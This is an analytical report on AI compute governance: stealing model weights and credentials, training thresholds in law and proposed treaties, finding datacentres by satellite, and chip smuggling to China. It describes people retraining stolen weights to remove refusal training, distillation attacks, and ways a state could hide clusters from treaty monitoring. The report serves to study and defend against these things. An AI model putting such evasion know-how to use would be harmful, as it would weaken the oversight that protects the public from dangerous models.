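
The thief doesn't need many other chips to run the stolen model. A one-terabyte model with a trillion weights fits on 13 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each, so two standard servers of eight can hold it with some room to spare. Renting those 16 H100s costs about $1,020 a day at Spheron's price. The provider would have no obvious reason to think that the model came from someone else's datacentre.

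The thief also escapes the owner's monitoring. Anthropic normally runs classifiers and monitoring alongside its released models to prevent misuse, on systems it controls. The stolen model keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, but a thief who has the weights can retrain it.

Leading companies release better models every few months, so a stolen model soon loses much of its commercial value. It remains just as dangerous, though, because a model that can help someone build a weapon can still do so after better models have appeared.

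Someone with ordinary access can also take part of a model's value. Kutscher uses the term "distillation attacks" for extracting a model's abilities through use, typically by asking it a great many questions and training another model on the answers. The result is an imitation rather than a copy, and making it takes far longer than copying a file. But every step of collecting the answers looks like a customer asking questions, and the owner cannot recall the imitation, just as it could not recall stolen weights.

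### Making a stolen credential worth less

Misuse of stolen credentials leaves weak traces, and a thief can act quickly, so defenders gain more from making credentials hard to steal and of little use once stolen than from trying to detect the misuse.

One way to guard against stolen credentials is to bind each credential to a physical device. An employee's laptop, or a small hardware key, holds a secret number that never leaves it. At each login the provider sends a random challenge, the device signs it using the secret number, and the provider checks the signature. A thief who has copied the employee's password but doesn't have the device can't produce the signature.

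Attackers can get around this. After a login, the system usually issues a token so that the user doesn't have to log in again for every request. A thief can steal the token instead, unless the provider binds it to the device too. Kutscher reports that attackers now collect long-lived tokens, and that they phone help desks and talk them into granting access. An intruder who has taken over the employee's laptop can use its secret number from there. Automated jobs are even harder to protect, because no employee is there to touch a hardware key when a program starts at night.

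Short-lived access limits how long a stolen token works. If the keys that supplied Jet Night had expired after an hour, and the thief had been unable to renew them, the victim would have lost around $125,000 instead of nearly $1 million. Access expires automatically, so this stops even thieves nobody has detected. But an hour is still plenty of time to copy a set of weights. A training run that lasts for months also has to renew its access automatically, which gives thieves a reason to attack the renewal system.

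Under the principle of least privilege, each credential allows only what its holder's work requires. Kutscher recommends enforcing this strictly. A key for querying a model shouldn't open the storage that holds the weights, and an engineer who maintains the billing system needs neither kind of access. Spending quotas apply the same idea to money by capping what a thief can spend with a stolen credential. But staff then have to request access they used to have, and a quota set too low will interrupt honest work.

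Limits on outgoing data protect model weights especially well, because the weights are far larger than the answers users receive. Suppose a group of servers answers 1,000 users at once and sends each of them 200 bytes of text a second, which is faster than anyone reads. If the operator caps the group's outgoing traffic at that total, 200 kilobytes a second, copying one terabyte takes about 58 days, even if a thief uses all of that capacity. A thief who could send data through 100 such groups would need only 14 hours, so the operator also has to prevent most machines from accessing the weights. The cap does not stop someone who uses the model without copying it, because the model's answers fit easily within it.

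There is little direct evidence of how much these measures achieve together. Enzoic reports that in IBM's study, breaches cost $225,622 less on average at organisations with tools for managing identity and access. That is under 5% of the average cost of $4.99 million, and organisations that buy such tools may also be more careful in other ways. Comparing only breached organisations also leaves out the break-ins that the tools prevented, which should be most of their benefit.

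Tight permissions make detection somewhat easier because they remove innocent explanations. If engineers may read the stored weights whenever they like, one more read is very weak evidence of misuse. But the honest owner of a credential meant only for querying the model has no reason to read the weights, so the provider can cancel the credential after a single attempt with little risk of locking out someone doing their job.

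## Choosing how large a use must be before it is watched

A government can't inspect every computer that could do AI work, so it has to choose a minimum size to inspect. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity, such as the FLOP used to train a model, with a fixed value. Anyone above that value faces closer scrutiny.

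A high threshold is easy to enforce because few operators exceed it and their sites are hard to hide, but it misses misuse that needs less compute. Lowering the threshold catches more misuse, but the defender has to find smaller sites and examine many more of them. The roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chip companies had sold by the end of 2025 would be enough for 625 clusters of 32,000, or 1.25 million clusters of 16. The real numbers are lower because companies concentrate their chips in larger clusters.

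In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a ban, led by the United States and China, on developing AI much smarter than humans. They judge that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that sites with 10,000 are probably fairly easy too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

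### Thresholds in chips, days and megawatts

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) summarises the two main laws in force. The EU AI Act requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies above 10^26 FLOP and requires developers to be open about their safety practices and to report incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million.

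Scher and colleagues propose much lower thresholds. They would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and would ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. Any run above 10^22 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. States would also have to register every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and keep it in a monitored facility.

The table converts these limits using the same assumptions as for the earlier forbidden training run: an H100 averages 40% of 10^15 FLOP per second, and each chip accounts for 1.4 kilowatts.

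| Training compute | What happens above it | H100 chip-days | H100s to finish in 90 days | Power draw | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | SB 53 duties | 2.9 million | 32,000 | 45 MW | 495 years |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act duties | 290,000 | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | 50 years |
| 10^24 FLOP | Proposed ban on training | 29,000 | 320 | 0.45 MW | 5 years |
| 10^23 FLOP | Proposed ban on further training of existing models | 2,900 | 32 | 0.045 MW | 6 months |
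| 10^22 FLOP | Proposed approval and monitoring | 290 | 3 | 0.005 MW | 18 days |

A cluster of 16 H100s would draw about 22 kilowatts. The times in the last column are sensitive to the assumptions. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips work on 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed, which is about two and a half times as fast as the speed used for the table. At that speed, 16 H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. A rule therefore has to specify which operations count.

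Outsiders could probably find a site large enough to reach California's threshold within 90 days of computing. Reaching the EU's threshold in the same time takes only about 3,200 H100s, fewer than the 10,000 at which outsiders can find most facilities, so the EU depends on developers to report their own runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that none of the jurisdictions it reviews has an independent technical way to check the reported figures.

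Under the proposed agreement, inspectors would not have to trust developers, but they would intrude on much smaller projects. At Spheron's price, a run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $18,000 in chip time. Before starting it, the developer would have to show the inspectors all its code and data and get written approval from both the American and Chinese inspectors on site.

Existing models fall on different sides of these thresholds. Rahman cites Epoch AI's estimates of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, which would put both above the EU's threshold and below California's. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

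Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposed agreements. Four specify a training limit, and the size at which they would ban a run ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. This thousandfold difference is understandable, since nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

### Matching the cluster limit to the training limit

A limit on clusters can help to enforce a limit on training runs, because a small cluster takes a long time to do a large job. With the assumptions above, a cluster of n H100s running for t days performs about

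n × t × 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP

The defender then has to guess how long an operator would be willing to wait. Rahman uses a model from Epoch AI in which a run is too long if a competitor could start later, with better chips, better software and more money, and still overtake it. The longest worthwhile run, in years, is

1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of computing power per dollar, software efficiency and spending. At current rates this comes to about four and a half months. Rahman estimates that an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues propose would slow all three so much that a run of about two years became worthwhile.

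A cluster limit of about 210 H100s would keep 10^24 FLOP out of reach for four and a half months. Keeping it out of reach for two years would require a limit of about 39, or 16 with the faster arithmetic that Scher and colleagues assume. An agreement that slows AI progress therefore needs a stricter cluster limit than would be needed without the agreement, because slower progress gives violators more time.

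The 2023 US executive order, in effect until January 2025, set two limits that did not match. It covered training runs above 10^26 FLOP and clusters faster than 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. A cluster just under that size could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days, so the cluster rule would not have exposed a developer who did not disclose such a run.

### Falling compute needs

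Developers keep finding better training methods and data, so each year they need less compute to reach a given level of capability. Estimates of how fast this happens vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a 2024 study which estimated that the compute needed falls by a factor of two to six each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten for training, with an 80% chance that the factor is between two and 50. At the high end, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, combines estimates of models' training compute with their benchmark scores and suggests that the factor might be 60.

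The newest estimate, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), is lower. It pools four estimates into a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. But the main one measures how fast the compute needed to run a model falls, for a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions. Epoch AI's guess is therefore a closer match for a training threshold, though its evidence is weak, as acknowledged in the essay.

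The table applies these rates for three years to a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after three years | H100s to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2× (Epoch AI, low end) | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 4,000 |
| 2.5× (Tadepalli) | 6 × 10^24 FLOP | 2,000 |
| 10× (Epoch AI, best guess) | 10^23 FLOP | 32 |
| 50× (Epoch AI, high end) | 8 × 10^20 FLOP | 1, in only 23 days |

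Even at Tadepalli's rate, a model that California's law would cover today would fall below the EU's threshold within three years. At Epoch AI's best guess of the rate, the cluster needed to train it would shrink from a 45-megawatt site to four standard servers.

The best guess may exaggerate what a small operator could do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that efficiency gains depend heavily on the size of the run. For models comparable to those trained with 10^15 FLOP, all the innovations it tested together reduced the compute needed by a factor of about eight, whereas an earlier study had estimated a factor of 22,000 over a decade. Most of the gain at large scale came from switching to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute.

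If that is where progress comes from, a developer with 32 chips gets much less of it. But the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, so the results for larger runs are extrapolations. Epoch AI thinks that much of the progress comes from better data, including data produced by stronger models, which could benefit small operators too.

Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a threshold of 10^26 FLOP that is meant to rise so that it always covers just a few leading systems. Training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year, so the threshold would have to rise 125-fold in three years. A rising threshold suits a regulator who worries about unfamiliar capabilities.

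Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments should keep the option of preventing dangerous models altogether, which requires lowering the threshold as training gets more efficient. If efficiency improves tenfold each year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to 10^21 within three years. Hobbyists could then exceed the limit, because 16 H100s can reach 10^21 FLOP in two days.

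Scher and colleagues therefore propose to restrict research into better training methods as well. Rahman assumes that the restrictions would slow software progress to 50% a year. The limit would then only have to fall to about 3 × 10^23 FLOP over three years. But Barnett expects a research ban to be hard to verify, and much less effective once AI systems can do the research themselves. The size threshold would then depend on a rule harder to check than the threshold itself.

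A threshold set in money also shifts over time, because the same sum buys more computing as chips improve. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. At Spheron's price, $100 million buys about 5 × 10^25 FLOP today.

### Harm below a training threshold

People can misuse a finished model without training it again. They can also get more out of it by letting it work longer on each problem, which adds nothing to its training compute. *Beyond Training* reviews the existing threshold regimes and finds that all of them count training compute and none attaches a duty to inference.

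Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further for some purpose, usually takes a small fraction of the original compute. Scher and colleagues set their lower limit at 10^23 FLOP for this reason. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of them had released the weights. An agreement can't stop people from using those models or making small changes to them, but it might stop them from making large improvements.

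Running a finished model is even harder to limit. The weights of the best openly released models take up about one terabyte, according to Barnett, and 16 H100s are enough to run a model of that size. A cluster that could run such a model would therefore go unregistered under even the strictest cluster limit considered here.

A cluster threshold works better than a training threshold for harms that require many copies of a model running at once. The 32,000 H100s that trained a model in 90 days could afterwards run about 2,000 copies of it, at 16 chips each. A rule about training runs would not cover those copies, but a register of large clusters would still include the site. Barnett similarly suggests that if a model becomes dangerous only when it uses a great deal of inference compute, it may have to run on large clusters that governments already monitor.

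Lowering the threshold is close to hopeless for models where a single copy is dangerous, and Barnett concludes that governments should prevent their training instead. Thresholds can also miss specialised models. The 2023 US order set a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, but AlphaFold 2 was trained with less than that.

### Thresholds as a first filter

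Sara Hooker argued against compute thresholds in 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* makes a similar argument by identifying three assumptions behind them: that someone can reliably measure or report training compute, that the threshold separates risky models from safer ones, and that it will keep doing so. The figures above give good reason to doubt the last two. The first is reasonable for a company that keeps proper records and wants to obey the law, but not for one that wants to hide a run.

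Earlier that year, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler had argued that a threshold is only a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. What to do about those models then depends on other evidence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* adds that a threshold can trigger an audit before training starts and spares smaller developers the burden. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends compute as an indirect but objective measure, provided that regulators can revise the threshold quickly.

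The strongest argument for thresholds is that they can be applied before training. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A developer does know roughly how much compute the training will use.

The argument that the threshold is only a first filter deals well with harmless models above it, since an unnecessary audit does little harm compared with a catastrophe. It is a poor answer to the problem of dangerous models below the threshold, because they are never examined more closely.

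The EU's AI Act offers a partial remedy. Article 51, as reproduced by the data-protection consultancy DATUREX, also allows the European Commission to designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. That could work for a model on public sale, but not for one the Commission doesn't know about.

The Commission can also change the threshold without a full vote of the European Parliament, but it has been slow to use this power. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were about to exceed the threshold and that the Commission had still not committed to updating it, although experts and EU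 governments had urged it to.

Exceeding the threshold now has more serious consequences. The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026 but kept the duties for the largest models, as Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* explains. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

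### Training spread over small sites

Rahman finds that spreading training over many small sites makes it harder to detect by size, but costs more. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, had already warned that governments might have to monitor even fairly small datacentres for this reason.

Lowering the threshold further is one response, but Rahman puts more weight on measures that don't depend on the size of any one site, such as a registry of who holds which chips, combined with checks on their location. Spreading the work across sites makes it less efficient, so the operator needs more chips in total and has to keep more of them off the registry.

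Another option is to limit the memory of unregistered clusters as well as their speed, since a site's memory limits the size of the model it can handle. Rahman estimates that this would raise the cost of a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP by roughly half. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues now counts both memory and speed. Few people outside datacentres would notice the limit, because ordinary research workstations stay well below it.

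Whistleblower programmes benefit from the number of people needed to buy, install and repair the equipment at every site, any of whom could report misuse. Rahman points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of the resulting penalty. Such a programme needs no new hardware, but a government can't easily reach or protect employees of a secret project in another country.

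Inspectors can check a tip by visiting a site at short notice, and evidence from one site may lead them to others. From 2011 to 2022, the United States and Russia carried out 18 inspections a year under their nuclear arms agreement. Rahman rates registries and whistleblowers as highly effective against companies and other private groups, but rates none of the four measures above medium against a state.

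## Finding large datacentres from outside

A size threshold constrains operators who hide their datacentres only if someone else can find the sites. Epoch AI's researchers have shown how much outsiders can find using permits, news reports and commercial satellite images. The researchers have no special access, so a government should be able to do at least as well.

### From a lead to a chip count

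The search starts with documents because satellite images of large areas are expensive. The Federation of American Scientists, a US research organisation, reports in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Even at the lowest price, photographing all of China once would cost about $144 million.

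Epoch AI takes its leads from company announcements, news, social media and other databases. For example, it first learned of Amazon datacentres in Mississippi from the New York Times. Its researchers then searched images of Madison County, saw a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana.

Developers often try to stay anonymous while planning a datacentre. According to Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, the United States has no public list of planned datacentres, and owners hide behind holding companies such as Meta's Wildcat LLC. But nearly every datacentre has backup generators, usually diesel. These pollute the air, so a US developer normally needs an air-quality permit. The application includes the number and power of the generators, and often the address and building plans. Many other countries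 publish much less.

Once the observer has a location, three kinds of equipment help distinguish a datacentre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators, and a substation, which converts grid electricity to a lower voltage. A large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

The cooling equipment also indicates how much power the site can use, because nearly all the electricity that chips draw turns into heat. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how a unit's capacity depends on its type, its floor area, and the number and size of its fans. The estimate is then

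IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the power available to computing equipment. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. At Google's datacentre in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow through the towers, as stated in a permit, converts to about 212 megawatts.

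The last step is to divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and the network. The observer therefore has to know which chips are inside, but can't tell from the roof. Epoch AI usually infers the chip type from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. A wrong guess can greatly distort the estimate of a site's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has about 1,180 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, Google Omaha about 840, and Huawei's site at Horinger about 480.

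### Huawei's site at Horinger

Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI datacentres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* traces it to 8 October 2023, when builders began clearing land in three zones after an official ceremony. Only two of the zones later got enough cooling equipment for AI chips.

A finished building can stand empty for months, so the researchers look for signs that the cooling is running. A satellite camera records different colours at slightly different moments, so spinning fans appear as coloured smears in the image. In March 2026, water vapour was rising from the towers of Building 1 but not from those of Building 4, which still had a crane over it. By 12 May, Building 4's fans were turning and cars were parked outside. The table gives running totals for the site.

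| Date | Buildings operating | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | 2 | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | 3 | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (projected) | 4 | 216 MW | 104,000 |
| February 2028 (projected) | 5 | 351 MW | 141,000 |

Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish report on Epoch AI's November 2026 analysis, gives a cooling capacity of 286 megawatts for the first four buildings. The table lists their IT power as 216 megawatts, which implies an overhead factor of about 1.3. As a check, the researchers also estimated the capacity of the substation (304 megawatts) and the backup generators (230 megawatts). These figures measure slightly different things, but they make it unlikely that the cooling estimate is off by a factor of two.

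The three operating buildings contain an estimated 113,000 Huawei chips, or one for every 1.5 kilowatts of IT power. This estimate assumes that Huawei installed the chips it was producing at the time, and that about 76% of the racks are in use, the reported rate for the surrounding district. The images can't confirm either assumption. If all the racks were in use, the site would have about 107,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000.

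By Epoch AI's estimate, Horinger had about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity in November. That would still be enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks if all of Horinger's chips could work on one job as efficiently as H100s.

For the timing condition, slow construction is more useful to a defender than the exact chip count. Twenty months passed between the start of land clearing and the opening of the first building, which gave anyone watching plenty of warning. It is harder to tell when a building starts operating. The published timeline has an almost nine-month gap, from June 2025 to March 2026, and a building that opened early in such a gap could finish a 90-day training run before anyone looked again. A government with its own satellites could look more often.

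### Coverage and accuracy

Epoch AI's database began with 13 sites, all in the United States. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimated their combined capacity at about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or around 15% of the AI compute that chip companies had delivered. The database now covers 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% chance that the true share was between 30% and 79%.

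The rest isn't necessarily hidden, because the researchers mostly leave out smaller sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* explains that, to be included, a site normally has to reach about 100 megawatts of IT power when complete, though the threshold is lower outside the United States. The 45-megawatt cluster in the earlier example of a forbidden training run falls well below that, so an American site of that size could be missing from the database without anyone having tried to hide it.

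A cooling unit can operate at different settings, so its true capacity could be half or twice the estimate. But where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, the cooling model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. This comparison somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because the researchers had adjusted the model to fit the same data. They think 80% of their IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for Horinger means between about 120 and 240 megawatts.

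Misidentified equipment can cause much larger errors. The researchers once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's datacentre in Wisconsin, which led them to estimate 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size.

Using several sources makes such mistakes easier to catch. For OpenAI's datacentre in Abilene, Texas, the researchers had six estimates, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and chose 147. Observers can also count the site's gas turbines. Grid Status' *Hype or Hyperscale* identified ten in the site's layout, each able to generate up to 36.8 megawatts, or 368 megawatts in total.

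Monitoring known sites is cheap. A recent high-resolution image costs between a few hundred and several thousand dollars. At $1,000 each, monthly images of all 96 sites would cost about $1.2 million a year.

### Checking what operators claim

Images can also show whether an operator is telling the truth about its site. The Federation of American Scientists checked two sites this way, including a 100-megawatt datacentre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On 21 April 2025, its developer Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 18 days earlier showed that even the foundations were unfinished. The steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but its original opening date also turned out to be far too early.

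The other site was xAI's first Colossus datacentre in Memphis. In spring 2025, photographs from a chartered plane showed 35 gas turbines where xAI had permission for 15. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Outside detection worked here, but the site's location was already well known, and a state running a secret project would not let people fly over its datacentre or complain about it publicly, as they can in the United States.

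The Federation doubts that satellite images are much use for finding datacentres without a lead, since even very large ones can look too generic to recognise. The images are better for following construction.

Thermal images can show that cooling equipment is running, not just that it exists, as ordinary images do. The British company SatVu launched a satellite on 30 March 2026 that can distinguish heat sources about 3.5 metres apart. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), SatVu claims that such images show which substation units and cooling equipment are active, often days or weeks before the owner announces that a site has opened. The page is aimed at investors and gives no error rates. SatVu also claims that monitoring works regardless of weather, although clouds block infrared light.

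SatVu's example is a bitcoin mine in Texas, whose chips were not doing AI work. From outside, a datacentre used to train a forbidden model looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions. An observer often doesn't know which company is using the chips either, because many rental deals are secret. One site may also run many jobs at once. Power readings taken inside can narrow down what the chips are doing, but the operator has to let someone in to take them.

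### Sites that outsiders miss

Smaller sites are harder to find because their cooling looks ordinary. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 10 megawatts of cooling but may occupy a building of only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so an array of towers on such a small building stands out. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

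The evidence for a detection limit of about 10 megawatts comes mainly from one image classifier, built by Joshua Clymer. It detected every datacentre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The test was small, and a high detection rate is not enough if the classifier also flags many factories. Intelligence agencies may do better with methods they don't publish.

There are also far more small sites to check than large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 datacentres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Electricity records aren't enough to identify the small sites, because millions of commercial customers use about as much power as a site with 100 H100-equivalents.

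AI chips can also be in a datacentre that looks ordinary from outside. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, but Epoch AI says they can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as the chips use more power in the same space.

Deliberate concealment makes large datacentres harder to find. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Thermal satellites would probably not detect the site once it was running, because it would usually change the surface temperature by less than natural variation does. But the state would need specialised shipyards and cable-laying ships, which observers can track.

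Maintenance is another obstacle. When Meta trained one of its models on 16,384 H100s, unexpected problems interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, and someone has to handle the equipment to fix many common faults. Teague and colleagues therefore think a state would be more likely to build underground or disguise the site as an ordinary industrial building.

Scher and Thiergart note that methods of detecting underground construction may not distinguish a datacentre from anything else. They also estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. Some naval reactors can produce that much, so a state might be able to power an underground datacentre without using the public grid.

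### The odds of finding a hidden site

Nobody has measured how often outsiders would find a large datacentre that a state was trying to hide. The published tests use datacentres whose locations were already known, so they leave out any site that has stayed hidden.

Counting chips gives a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips can be identified. They think many of the rest could also be traced, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. This limit is loose because a million H100s would be enough for 31 clusters of 32,000 chips.

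Combining several methods improves the odds of finding a datacentre if they fail for different reasons. Suppose satellite images, power records and informants each have a 50% chance of exposing a site. If these chances were independent, at least one method would succeed 87.5% of the time. But a state that disguises the building will probably also hide the power supply and choose its staff carefully, so the true figure would be lower.

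The closest precedent for finding hidden datacentres is the search for secret nuclear plants. The National Academies' *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) concluded that inspectors could verify declared stocks at declared sites with high confidence, but warned that undeclared ones could also exist. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the IAEA's safeguards concentrated on declared facilities, especially before the 1990s, and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. However, every weapons programme behind those undeclared facilities was discovered or ended before it produced a weapon. Intelligence agencies sometimes tipped off the inspectors.

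This record is encouraging, but it probably overstates the chance of catching a secret AI project in time. Nuclear programmes usually took years, whereas a state that built a datacentre in four months, the fastest time so far, could finish a 90-day run seven months after breaking ground. Nuclear work can also leave traces of material that inspectors find in dust samples, while computing leaves nothing comparable. Lawful datacentres are also far more numerous than lawful enrichment plants, so a secret datacentre can blend in more easily.

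A datacentre is easier to find because it needs many specialised parts besides AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using suppliers' records to find hidden sites and inspecting suspicious buildings. It also suggests checking the design of declared datacentres, as the IAEA does for nuclear facilities, to make sure they have no hidden rooms. Inspections and design checks need the host state's consent, but other governments can question suppliers on their own territory without it.

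## Checking where the chips are

A secret datacentre needs AI chips, and in most known smuggling cases the chips left the United States with papers that looked valid. For example, a manufacturer would sell servers to a company in Malaysia, which did not need a US licence to receive them at the time, and the company would send them on to China. By then the seller had been paid and the defender could no longer control the hardware. To prevent this, a defender has to keep checking where the chips are after the sale.

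### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. At the middle estimate, the smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI compute and would be enough for 20 clusters of 32,000 H100s, each of which could train a model using 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

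The researchers estimated the total in two ways. They added up the chips named in indictments and press investigations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for exaggerated allegations and unnoticed smuggling. They also estimated sales inside China from the number of sellers and how much each one sells. The results were 530,000 and 700,000, but each range spans roughly a factor of ten, so their agreement is weak evidence. The first estimate depends heavily on the assumption that about 25% of smuggled compute has come to light. Epoch AI based that figure partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and thinks the true rate could be from 10% to 80%.

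Two cases make up about 90% of the 282,000. One is the prosecution of people linked to the server maker Super Micro. The other, which is much less certain, involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says Nvidia "counted every one", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of Megaspeed's chips went to China.

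Public records show only a small part of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched trade data and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. The shipments were worth $13.4 million, about half a percent of the sales in the Super Micro case.

### What gave the smugglers away

*Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (KEDT, 2025) cites prosecutors who say that Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, was the first person convicted of diverting AI chips. His company had been inactive for ten years before it began buying H100s and H200s in October 2024. *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* (Covering Katy News) reports that its first shipment left in November, and that Commerce Department agents stopped a shipment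 of 32 chips in Atlanta 91 days later. In a related case in May 2025, an undercover agent watched workers relabel chips in a New Jersey warehouse, and agents seized equipment worth more than $30 million the next day. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of Hsu's chips reached China.

The Super Micro case is far larger. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes a company in Southeast Asia that bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits, but two of the defendants worked to get the holds lifted, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked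 employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). A contractor has since pleaded guilty to four counts, The Indian Express reports in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Super Micro's co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant is still at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro.

On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of a California computer company on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Their evidence includes bank records and emails. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes one email in which a Malaysian official was told that 27 servers shipped to Kuala Lumpur had all gone on to China.

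Sellers have also blocked some attempts before any chips moved. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes an alleged $170 million order for 750 servers that one company's compliance checks stopped. The buyers placed the order in October 2023, and the government brought its case in March 2026. A defence lawyer told Gerut that most such investigations take years.

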